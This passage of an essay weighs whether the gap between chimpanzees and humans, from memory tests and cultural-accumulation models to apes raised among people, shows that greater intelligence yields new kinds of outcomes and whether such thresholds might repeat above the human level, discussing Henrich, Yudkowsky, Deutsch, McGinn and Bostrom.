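Some chimpanzees can remember the positions of five numerals, so they ought to have abstract rules if room for four items in memory were enough. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested three pairs of mother and infant chimpanzees against nine university students. According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, between four and nine numerals appeared on a touchscreen before blank squares replaced them. The chimpanzee or student then had to touch the squares in the ascending order of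 the numerals they had replaced.

The best chimpanzee was a young male called Ayumu. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) report that he and the students each got about 79 percent right when five numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 38 percent, while Ayumu scored about the same as before. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults. But Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored lower than the students, according to National Geographic's *Chimps trump university students at memory task*.

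Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the students had no practice. Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice, and their accuracy matched his. Two other students later did substantially better than Ayumu after training. These results remove the evidence for Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably remember digits better than people do. But Ayumu could still hold five items in memory, which is a problem for a simple version of the capacity theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that remembering five positions requires less capacity than relating five things to one another. In that case, the number of items isn't enough to measure capacity, and the ability to relate them begins to look like the one that Penn and colleagues describe.

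Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made a much larger comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The tests took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for the two groups of tasks and some of the tasks within them.

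| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Finding a reward from a person's cues | 84 | 63 | 65 |
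| Recognising what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans differ from other apes mainly in specialised social skills, because greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead overall on the physical tasks as well as the social ones. They also allowed for an explanation closer to that of Penn and colleagues. The children did better on three physical tasks that involved working out a cause before acting, so they may have been better at understanding causes they couldn't see, including other people's intentions.

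The social average depends heavily on social learning, which was tested in only three trials but counts as much as communication or understanding other minds. Without it, the averages are about 69 percent for the children and 49 percent for the chimpanzees, which reduces the gap from 38 points to 20. The children were also only two and a half, and Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do whatever children can until the children are about three. Equal scores on physical tasks at two and a half therefore don't rule out a large general difference later, although the capacity theory then has to explain why the social gap opens so early.

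Critics object that humans designed and administered the tests. The children watched and followed members of their own species, with a parent in the room, while the apes had to learn from another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, whether apes interacted with humans or other apes made no significant difference. They also found the apes bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain the low scores.

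The reply partly answers the objection, but the social scores are still a doubtful measure of intelligence. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on the physical tasks but better on the social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live with humans. The social tasks may therefore largely measure how readily a subject pays attention to people. The objection is weaker against the physical results, because the chimpanzees matched the children on those tasks despite any disadvantage.

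In another case, apes failed with one method but succeeded with a different one. Redshaw and Suddendorf reported in 2016 that apes could not prepare for two possible outcomes. When a reward could fall from either of two openings in a tube, the apes typically held a hand under only one. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, objected that apes don't naturally catch things by covering openings with their palms. These researchers instead hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each attached to one end of the same rope. Pulling only one end brought that container within reach but put the other out of reach for good. A chimpanzee that didn't know where the apple was had to pull both ends together to be sure of getting it.

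Six chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when the containers were opaque than when they were transparent (*p* = 0.003). In a second experiment, both containers were opaque, and nine chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they had not seen which one the apple went into (*p* = 0.044). The samples were small and the second result was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the differences were in the direction expected if the chimpanzees took both possibilities into account.

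In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities and collective context strengthens this behavior*, Warren, Pilgrim and Aellen (2026) again tested chimpanzees with a tube that had two openings. More than half the chimpanzees covered both ends on their own, and they did so more often when a second chimpanzee was present. The researchers had expected single chimpanzees to fail and pairs to succeed by covering one end each. These results show that the earlier failures do not reflect a limit of the species. Success is harder to interpret, because a chimpanzee might cover both ends because food could come from each, without understanding that it can come from only one at a time.

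Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes experiments, published in 2025, that tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. Researchers in Uganda hid food in one of several boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose a box. They then gave it a second clue, which sometimes conflicted with the first, and let it choose again. The chimpanzees generally switched only if the new clue was stronger. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box after hearing something rattle inside, and the experimenter then took a stone out of that box. The chimpanzee switched to another box, as it should if it concluded that the stone had made the noise.

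Engelmann, who also worked on these experiments, finds the behaviour hard to explain unless chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. If they do, that would count against Penn and colleagues' view, because judging that one clue undermines another looks like reasoning about a relation between relations. A simpler explanation is that the chimpanzees had learned to expect no apple where they saw a stone. Either way, they are better at using evidence than many psychologists had assumed, which fits the capacity theory's prediction of partial success.

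Every person in these studies grew up among people who talked, taught and used symbols, and equal practice and better-suited equipment cannot remove this inequality between the species. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether such external symbol systems produce the gap that Penn and colleagues attribute to the mind itself. This is a serious possibility, because some chimpanzees improved after learning tokens. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy expected that the cognitive skills of a child who somehow grew up alone on a desert island would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much".

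## Whether intelligence or accumulated culture made the difference

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich doubts that an adult stranded on a desert island would do much better than a child. In his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he collects cases of European explorers who starved in places where other people had lived for generations.

In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the interior of Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour, and the explorers began gathering and grinding it themselves. Wills wrote in his journal that he was eating plenty of it but getting weaker. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had apparently not learned how the Yandruwandha made it safe. Both men died that winter, but their companion John King lived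 with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party found him. Earlier, all 129 men of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition had died, although they had brought provisions for several years and Inuit families lived and raised children in the same region.

Henrich's explanation is the main rival to the cause premise. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarises it as the claim that humans live in so many habitats, and dominate most other animals there, because of the products of cumulative culture rather than individual intelligence.

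The explorers are good evidence that individual intelligence is not enough. Burke and Wills had a strong motive, several weeks and an example to follow, and they still couldn't work out how to prepare the plant. But they had the same kind of brain as the people who outlived them, so comparing the two groups can't show how much the human brain contributed. That would require comparing the Yandruwandha with apes that had received the same instruction.

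### The long delay

The long delay before farming has the same limitation, since brains hardly changed during it. Culture alone doesn't explain the timing either. People were making shell beads and fixing stone points to handles tens of thousands of years before they planted crops, so they already had traditions to build on. Climate may be part of the explanation. During the last ice age, the climate swung sharply and the air contained less carbon dioxide, both of which would have made farming unreliable. After the climate settled, people on several continents took up farming independently within a few thousand years. This similar timing is easier to explain if people had long been capable of farming but conditions had prevented it than if each population had to wait for a rare invention.

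### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the deep-learning researcher Yudkowsky replied to in 2017, cited the importance of culture to argue that a smarter machine would not be proportionally more powerful. In passages that MIRI reproduces, he describes human intelligence as "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he writes, would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He adds that children who grow up in the wild become "effectively animals" and can't learn language later.

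Yudkowsky answered the point about children by comparing their development to that of sight. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop well without light, but nobody concludes that the light contains the instructions for seeing. When something is always present in a species' environment, the species tends to evolve genes that depend on it. Human children have always grown up among other people, so their minds may need company and talk to develop, however much of the finished mind comes from outside.

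This is a good reply to the idea that a brain without culture is nearly blank, but a weaker reply to Henrich. Light doesn't give the eye anything that earlier generations had to discover, whereas a Yandruwandha child who learns to prepare nardoo benefits from other people's trial and error. A person can have a fully developed mind and still lack that knowledge, as Wills did.

Yudkowsky's more important point is that human civilisation taught itself. "We didn't learn from aliens," he wrote. If culture explains what humans achieved, someone still has to explain why other apes accumulated so little of it. (The AI researcher Quintin Pope later used the role of culture to argue against treating human evolution as a model for AI.)

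He also argued that large numbers of people are a poor substitute for a better mind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters, and Kasparov won. The game is evidence that people's intelligence doesn't combine efficiently, but it doesn't separate the effects of intelligence and culture, because Kasparov had spent his life studying games that other people had recorded.

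### A model of how skill accumulates

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had already built a model in which both population size and mental ability matter. In it, *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most end up less skilled than that expert, though a few do better through luck or experiment. The model assumes their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak lies below the expert's skill by an amount α, the copying loss, and β measures how widely the learners' attempts spread.

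Two properties of the curve give the result. First, its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. Second, the best of *N* learners is on average β ln *N* better than the average learner. (The chance that all *N* fall below a given level is the chance for one learner multiplied by itself *N* times, and for a Gumbel curve this shifts the whole curve upwards by β ln *N* without changing its shape.) Each generation therefore gains β ln *N* by learning from the best person instead of an average one, and loses α − 0.577β in the copying. The net change in average skill is

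−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows only if this is positive, which requires

*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577).

For a skill with α/β = 7, the threshold is about 616 learners (e^6.423). A smaller group gradually loses the skill even if everyone tries to learn it from the best practitioner. With α/β = 5, the threshold is about 83 learners (e^4.423).

The ratio depends on both the skill and the learners. A barbed spear is harder to copy than a club, and people who understand what an expert is trying to do presumably lose less when they copy. A group of 84 people can sustain a skill that previously required 617 if better minds reduce the ratio from 7 to 5. Henrich assumed that mental ability is the same in all human societies, so using his model to compare species goes beyond his own use of it.

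Better copying does not always help, because if everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and the skill would never change. In the model, improvements come from lucky mistakes and experiments, so the most useful learners lose little of the skill on average but still try different things.

Population size, by contrast, has only a logarithmic effect. Each doubling adds the same 0.69β, whether the group grows from 50 to 100 or from 5 million to 10 million. With an arbitrarily chosen ratio of 20, a species would need about 270 million learners in contact with one another, far more than any ape population has had. A moderate difference in the ability to copy can therefore determine whether knowledge builds up.

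Taken literally, the formula also implies that enough apes could build up any skill, in which case nothing humans have done would pass the reach test. This comes from the assumption, built into the curve's long tail, that somebody in a large enough crowd will always surpass the expert by chance. But if apes can't understand some step in a technique, adding more of them may never produce one who can.

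### The Tasmanian evidence

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, from which Henrich estimates 800 to 1,000 potential learners for any one skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

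The archaeological record contains signs that the islanders lost skills their ancestors had. Those ancestors made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Later layers contain no bone tools. Fish bones also disappear, about 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals rather than from fish that people caught.

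A cold climate doesn't seem to explain why the Tasmanians had so few tools. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived even further south but had fishing nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and remained in contact with larger populations to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians continued to weave baskets, build seaworthy bark canoes and mine ochre, all of which are harder. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss, the harder skills should have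 disappeared first.

These critics also reject the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learn only from their parents, population size has no effect. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper dealt with this. If people copy the expert a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the expression for the change in skill is multiplied by *p*. Skill changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero.

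Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size together with at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Two, both of food-producing societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also reports a link in 40 farming and herding groups. Henrich and colleagues respond that a group's own population is the wrong measure if its members also learn from neighbouring groups. They are probably right, but this makes their hypothesis hard to test until someone measures who learns from whom.

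Their reply left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. On the published evidence, the critics have the stronger case about Tasmania. Experiments give some support to the general idea that larger groups retain more knowledge, but those experiments are also disputed.

In a 2013 experiment described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After seeing a demonstration, the students made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Derex and colleagues reported that larger groups forgot less, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills. Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse.

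In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi gave jigsaw puzzles to 80 people arranged in chains. Some participants could look at three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, and others at only one. The number of pieces fitted rose over the generations when participants could see three puzzles, but not when they could see one. All the participants were human, so the study tested the effect of group size and does not show what a different kind of mind would do.

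### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

That requires giving the same problem to several species. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues built a puzzle box with three stages that had to be completed in order. Sliding a door exposed a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children, who were three or four years old. Each group worked on the box together, so its members could learn from one another.

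| Participants | Time with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys (22 in one year, 18 in the next) | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In further groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve all three stages, but the others still did little better.

The children helped each other. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases of teaching, such as telling another child which button to push, and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. The researchers saw no teaching among the animals, and no animal voluntarily gave away food. Nine of the 15 children who reached the last stage had received teaching, while none of the eight who failed the first stage had. They concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity together.

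A follow-up, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, weakens that conclusion. It added a condition in which children worked alone, and some of them still reached the final stage. Solving the box therefore did not require learning something that no individual could invent. The difference between children and chimpanzees may instead have been in individual problem-solving, since a child could find in a couple of hours what almost no chimpanzee found in thirty.

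Two experiments published in 2024 did test what individuals could invent. In one, at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in two groups had access to a food dispenser for three months. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and push the drawer back. None succeeded, although they tried hard enough to break the lid off in both enclosures. The experimenters then trained one chimpanzee in each group. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reports that 14 others then learned the sequence, each after seeing it performed at least nine times. Another chimpanzee saw it performed 406 times and never managed it.

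In the other experiment, Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box in which a bumblebee had to push one tab out of the way before it could push a second and reach sugar solution. No untrained bee solved it in up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by at first rewarding them for the initial step, which had no natural payoff. They then paired these bees with 15 untrained ones, and five of the 15 learned both steps without ever receiving the extra reward.

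So animals with brains as small as a bee's can sometimes learn from others what they fail to invent. The time limits weaken this evidence, because the reach test allows unlimited time rather than three months. Even so, the results undermine the view that humans accumulated culture simply because only they can copy what they couldn't have invented.

Morgan and Feldman find faithful copying in other species too, and propose that human culture is open-ended because people can put together long sequences of actions, with goals inside larger goals, and can add a further step wherever it is useful. For example, a person who can follow a recipe for a sauce can also use that sauce as an ingredient in another recipe. If they are right, the open-endedness of human culture depends on a property of individual minds.

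Stone tools give some idea of when human ancestors began to depend on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault measured the complexity of toolmaking over the last 3.3 million years by counting the distinct steps in each manufacturing sequence. To estimate what people could do without inherited knowledge, they used the tools of other primates and experiments in which inexperienced people broke stones. Those tools and experiments involved sequences of one to six steps.

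Until about 1.8 million years ago, the ancient techniques had 2 to 4 steps. Over the next 1.2 million years they had 4 to 7, hardly more than an individual might invent. From about 600,000 years ago they had 5 to 18. The longer sequences included methods in which the toolmaker shapes a block of stone so that a later blow will detach a flake of the intended form.

Brains had roughly doubled in volume before this increase, so much of their growth seems to have come before culture clearly exceeded what individuals could invent on their own. This fits the view that greater intelligence made cumulative culture possible. But the order is uncertain, because wooden tools and knowledge of plants leave few traces, and hominins may have relied on inherited knowledge of this kind much earlier. Brains also continued to grow after 600,000 years ago, when intelligence and accumulated culture may both have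 made a difference.

### Apes raised among people

The most direct way to separate the effects of intelligence and accumulated culture is to give human culture to apes and withhold it from humans. Researchers have tried the former several times.

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. At first Gua did better than Donald at some things, including obeying spoken requests. But she never said a word, and Donald began to imitate her food calls. Keith and Catherine Hayes started raising a chimpanzee called Viki in 1947 and spent years teaching her to speak. She learned to say rough versions of four words, "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up".

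Speech was an unfair test of chimpanzees because they have poor control of their voices. Kanzi, the bonobo in Bostrom's comparison with Edward Witten, learned to communicate by pointing at symbols on a board. He began learning them by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. In a test of 660 spoken requests, many deliberately odd, he responded correctly to 72 percent, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. But her speech soon developed beyond his use of symbols.

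Upbringing among people also seems to change how apes learn. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* notes that apes usually imitate poorly compared with young children, and often reach the same goal in their own way instead of copying the method they saw. But in 1993, Michael Tomasello and colleagues found that chimpanzees raised by people copied new actions on objects about as well as young children did, and much better than chimpanzees raised by their mothers. The experiment included only three chimpanzees from each kind of upbringing.

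Kanzi also learned to make stone tools. Starting in 1990, the archaeologist Nicholas Toth showed him how to knock sharp flakes off a stone, and Kanzi used the flakes to cut a cord and open a box of food. He discovered for himself that he could also make flakes by throwing the stone at a hard floor. After years of practice, his flakes were still cruder than those hominins were making 2.6 million years ago.

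Culture therefore improves what an ape can do, in some cases up to the level of a small child, but no ape raised this way has contributed to a growing body of knowledge. This result isn't conclusive, because researchers raised these apes singly or in small groups, and according to Henrich's model, a group that small would lose its skills even if its members were human. A fair comparison would require a large community of such apes over many generations, which nobody has tried.

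### Humans deprived of culture

Nobody can ethically carry out the second exchange, so the evidence comes from children who grew up in isolation. Authorities in Los Angeles discovered one such girl, Genie, in 1970, after she had spent most of her first 13 years shut in a room. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. Cases like hers fit Chollet's remark about feral children, but they are weak evidence for it because these children also suffered neglect and often violence, and some may have had disabilities from birth.

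Deaf children in Nicaragua provide a better case. Until the late 1970s most of them lived apart and had only the gestures they used with their families. A new school in Managua then brought many of them together. Their teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but in the playground and on the buses the children began to combine their gestures into a common set of signs. Younger children who joined in the 1980s made the signs more regular, and within about a decade the children had a new language. Ann Senghas and other linguists found that the later arrivals used more grammar than the older signers they had learned from.

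These children had some culture. They lived in houses, ate cooked food and could see hearing people talking, though they couldn't follow what was said. But they lacked an accessible language, the main means of passing on the rest of human culture, and as a group they created one. The apes received a language from their teachers and did not develop it further.

### Shares or factors

The two exchanges suggest that neither intelligence nor accumulated culture has much effect without the other. Human culture increased the abilities of the apes Gua and Kanzi, but far less than it increases a child's. If the effects of intelligence and culture simply added together, the same culture should have helped apes and children equally.

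A rectangle's area is its length times its width, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the area is due to the length. Similarly, suppose a change in minds doubles what a group can achieve and a change in culture triples it. Starting from 1, the first change alone would add 1 and the second alone would add 2. Together they would add 5, and the extra 2 can't be credited to either change by itself.

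A statistician could still divide the credit by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In this example, minds would get 39 percent and culture 61 percent. But this method requires the two factors to be independent, and in human evolution each helped to produce the other, so no percentage describes their shares. Hominins could accumulate culture only once their minds were good enough, and the culture then changed the conditions under which their minds evolved. For instance, people who had learned to control fire could cook, and cooked food supplies more energy for a large brain.

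We can still say which mattered more in a particular comparison. Culture accounts for most of the difference between the first *Homo sapiens* and the Apollo astronauts. The difference between humans and chimpanzees comes mostly from the mind, since even chimpanzees with human teachers have built up nothing comparable to human culture. Henrich and Chollet are discussing the first comparison, and Yudkowsky is discussing the second, which is the one the cause premise depends on.

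The premise is therefore still plausible if it means that greater intelligence made new kinds of outcomes possible by allowing people to accumulate culture. Wills's journal illustrates why it is wrong to claim that a more intelligent individual produces them unaided. A narrower explanation is that humans gained a talent for learning from one another and little else. The 2024 experiments are evidence against this, because chimpanzees and even bees can learn from others what they fail to invent, yet neither has built a technology. Teaching and better imitation probably helped people build technologies, but people also had to understand what they copied well enough to add the next step.

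## Whether the step can be repeated above the human level

Once people understood techniques well enough to add a step, they could keep adding steps, and a more intelligent agent might only add them faster. For the continuation premise to be true, the agent must achieve results that people cannot.

The single-threshold hypothesis is that greater intelligence brings new kinds of outcomes at only one threshold, which humans have already crossed, and that further gains bring only improvements of degree. The repeating hypothesis is that sufficiently large gains in intelligence keep bringing new kinds of outcomes, above the human level as well as below it. The history from apes to spaceflight fits both hypotheses, because both imply that the step to human intelligence brought new kinds of outcomes.

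### Steps from zero to one

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans gained two things chimpanzees lack, and that nothing can repeat the change from having neither to having both. These are a symbolic language, in which humans can represent and develop complex ideas, and technology that each generation improves. Physicists began with no theory and can now predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. Other animals use only the energy they digest, whereas people now harness hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and harnessing still more would change only the quantity.

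The planets example is convincing, since no amount of intelligence could improve much on the prediction of next year's eclipses. But the argument is weak in general, because any first can be described as a step from zero to one, including the first run of a nuclear reactor in 1942. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the same point about the steam engine, which nobody can invent twice, although people have kept inventing other things. So even though language can't begin again, humans may still lack some other ability that would matter as much.

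Vinding also says that both leaps happened mainly between early humans and people today, through culture. If so, they are poor evidence about what happens when individual minds improve, whichever hypothesis one prefers.

Yudkowsky sets out and rejects a better version of the single-threshold argument. In this version, the decisive change may have been that knowledge began to accumulate at all, so going from passing on none of what individuals learn to passing on 1 percent might matter more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent.

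Whether the step can be repeated depends on how knowledge builds up. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of what it knows. The total settles at 1/(1 − *r*), the same formula as for neutrons in a reactor below its threshold. The total is 1 when *r* is 0, about 1.01 when *r* is 0.01, and 100 when *r* is 0.99. In this simple model, nearly all the gain comes as *r* approaches 1. Yudkowsky asks why the printing press made such a difference if speech and writing had already taken humans past the only threshold that mattered.

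He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way over any of them, and he is "extremely skeptical" that none lie ahead. The thresholds he suggests may lie ahead include the ability to expand onto new hardware, to rewrite one's own source code and to reason without error through very long sequences of steps. Humans lack these abilities, but nobody has shown that they would matter the way language did. Expanding onto more hardware could be just another way of adding numbers and effort.

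### Universal computers and universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to think that there is no threshold above the human level. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind could, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", both of which technology can equalise. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained.

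Alan Turing introduced the idea of a universal computer in 1936. He described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, following a finite table of rules. For each symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state to enter next. Turing proved that one such machine can do the work of any other by reading a coded copy of the other machine's table from its tape and following the rules. Universal computers may need different amounts of time and tape, but given enough of both, each can calculate whatever the others can.

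Deutsch extended this from calculation to physical objects. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that a program could in principle emulate whatever physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone wants. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that this remained a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. A brain is a physical object, so a program could emulate one, and a person with a pencil could follow that program's rules by hand.

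Humans seem to have crossed a threshold here. Most people could learn to follow Turing's rules in an afternoon, but nobody has taught an ape to carry out whatever list of instructions it is given. Yudkowsky objects that most complex systems are universal, and that an immortal mouse would be too. That seems true of the mouse only if someone else builds the apparatus that turns its movements into a calculation, since a mouse can't look up a rule in a table.

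The argument from universality leaves out time. Yudkowsky estimates that a single 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ operations one after another in a day. A person doing one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 3.2 million years to do as many, which is roughly the age of the oldest claimed stone tools. Adding more people doesn't help if each operation depends on the result of the one before.

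Other calculations are easier to share out. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) performs roughly two operations per parameter each time it produces a word or part of a word. At one operation per second, those 2 × 10¹¹ operations would take one person about 6,300 years. A billion people could do the arithmetic in 200 seconds if they could exchange results instantly, which they couldn't.

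Deutsch answers that technology will equalise speed and memory. If he means that people will have fast computers to run the AI's program, then the AI is doing the thinking, and crediting people with everything it discovers would be like crediting apes with the Moon landing. If he means that people will enlarge their own minds, those people will be more intelligent than humans are now, and any new results they produce will support the continuation premise. This is clear in a review of his book on the website Fourmilab, which says that people could explain everything either by persisting or by building tools, and suggests that those tools may eventually include our own "intellectually transcendent descendents".

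Another dispute is whether a person working by hand would understand anything. Yudkowsky argues that someone who can't learn linear algebra still wouldn't understand it even after simulating the mathematician John von Neumann with endless time and paper. Einstein remarked that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, and a contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies similarly that the understanding would belong to the person and the pencil together. Both points may be right, but the precedent argument is about outcomes, and a bridge designed by the simulated von Neumann would stand up whether or not the person with the pencil understood it.

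More importantly, somebody has to find the program before anyone can follow it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible strings of 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Deutsch agrees that the space of ideas is too large to search exhaustively. Nor can a program found by blind search count as a human achievement, just as a lucky success doesn't count as an ape's achievement. Deutsch thinks that minds explore the space by making guesses and criticising them, and that every thinking being must create knowledge this way. Even if he is right, some minds might make far better guesses than others.

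Deutsch also has to explain why universal explainers made so little progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He believes that early cultures trained children so harshly to conform that they became unable to think of anything new. He offers little direct evidence for this and mostly infers it from the lack of progress. An unstable climate and small populations could also explain much of the delay. Whatever the reason, being universal explainers was not enough to lead people to any particular discovery.

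### Truths that human concepts may not reach

People might also be unable to form a concept that some result requires. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't grasp the property of being an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could be puzzled by how matter behaves but could never explain that behaviour in terms of atoms too small to see.

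McGinn thinks humans are unable to understand how the brain produces consciousness. He calls it dogmatic to claim that our species can know everything at its present stage of evolution, and asks the reader to imagine the same claim about Cro-Magnons.

McGinn's comparison with Cro-Magnons weakens his case. Cro-Magnons were *Homo sapiens* who lived in Europe tens of thousands of years ago, and people with much the same brains later discovered the electron. McGinn also concedes that John Locke now looks wrong to have thought, in the seventeenth century, that the true science of matter was permanently beyond us. Long failure to understand something is therefore weak evidence that people can't understand it. Our successes aren't strong evidence that we can understand everything, though, because nobody can list the concepts that people are unable to form. Yudkowsky notes that every future technology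 we can imagine seems to be within our abilities, and he rightly gives this little weight.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that people may be able to represent an answer even if they can't grasp it psychologically. Physicists use quantum mechanics to design lasers, though many say they can't picture what it describes. People can also grasp some machine discoveries. For example, chess grandmasters have learned concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program.

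Closure would support the continuation premise only if there were some truth that people could not even write down or test, and a practical result depended on that truth. McGinn's argument allows for such truths, but his own example has no obvious practical result.

### The first species able to start

Humans may be far below the limit of intelligence even if they have crossed an important threshold. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because they got there first. If natural selection raises intelligence slowly, some species will eventually become just able to start a civilisation. Civilisation then develops much faster than brains evolve, so the people who build it will be only slightly more intelligent than the minimum.

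The long delay before farming complicates this. If climate caused the delay, some much earlier population may already have been intelligent enough to farm. But brains changed little during the delay, so humans can't have moved far above the minimum in that time. The delay is a bigger problem for the assumption that intelligence was still rising. Perhaps it had reached a biological limit, such as how large a head can pass through the birth canal or how much energy the body can spare for the brain. Such a limit would apply to large-brained apes but not to machines.

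Bostrom's argument makes it unlikely that humans are just below a general ceiling, since it would be a coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation were close to the maximum possible for any mind. But it leaves open whether there are more thresholds in between. Humans could be barely over the only one, and minds far above ours could be faster and more reliable but produce nothing new in kind. The same limitation applies to Bostrom's (2009) claim, in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. Removing that limit would mainly bring results sooner.

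### What the growth of the brain shows

If each further gain in intelligence had been worth much less than the last, hominin evolution should show some sign of it. Yudkowsky looks for one in how the body divides its energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and some of that share could have gone to the immune system instead. In a species close to equilibrium, a little extra energy should improve reproductive success by about the same amount wherever the body uses it. Otherwise, natural selection would favour individuals whose bodies shifted energy to the better use.

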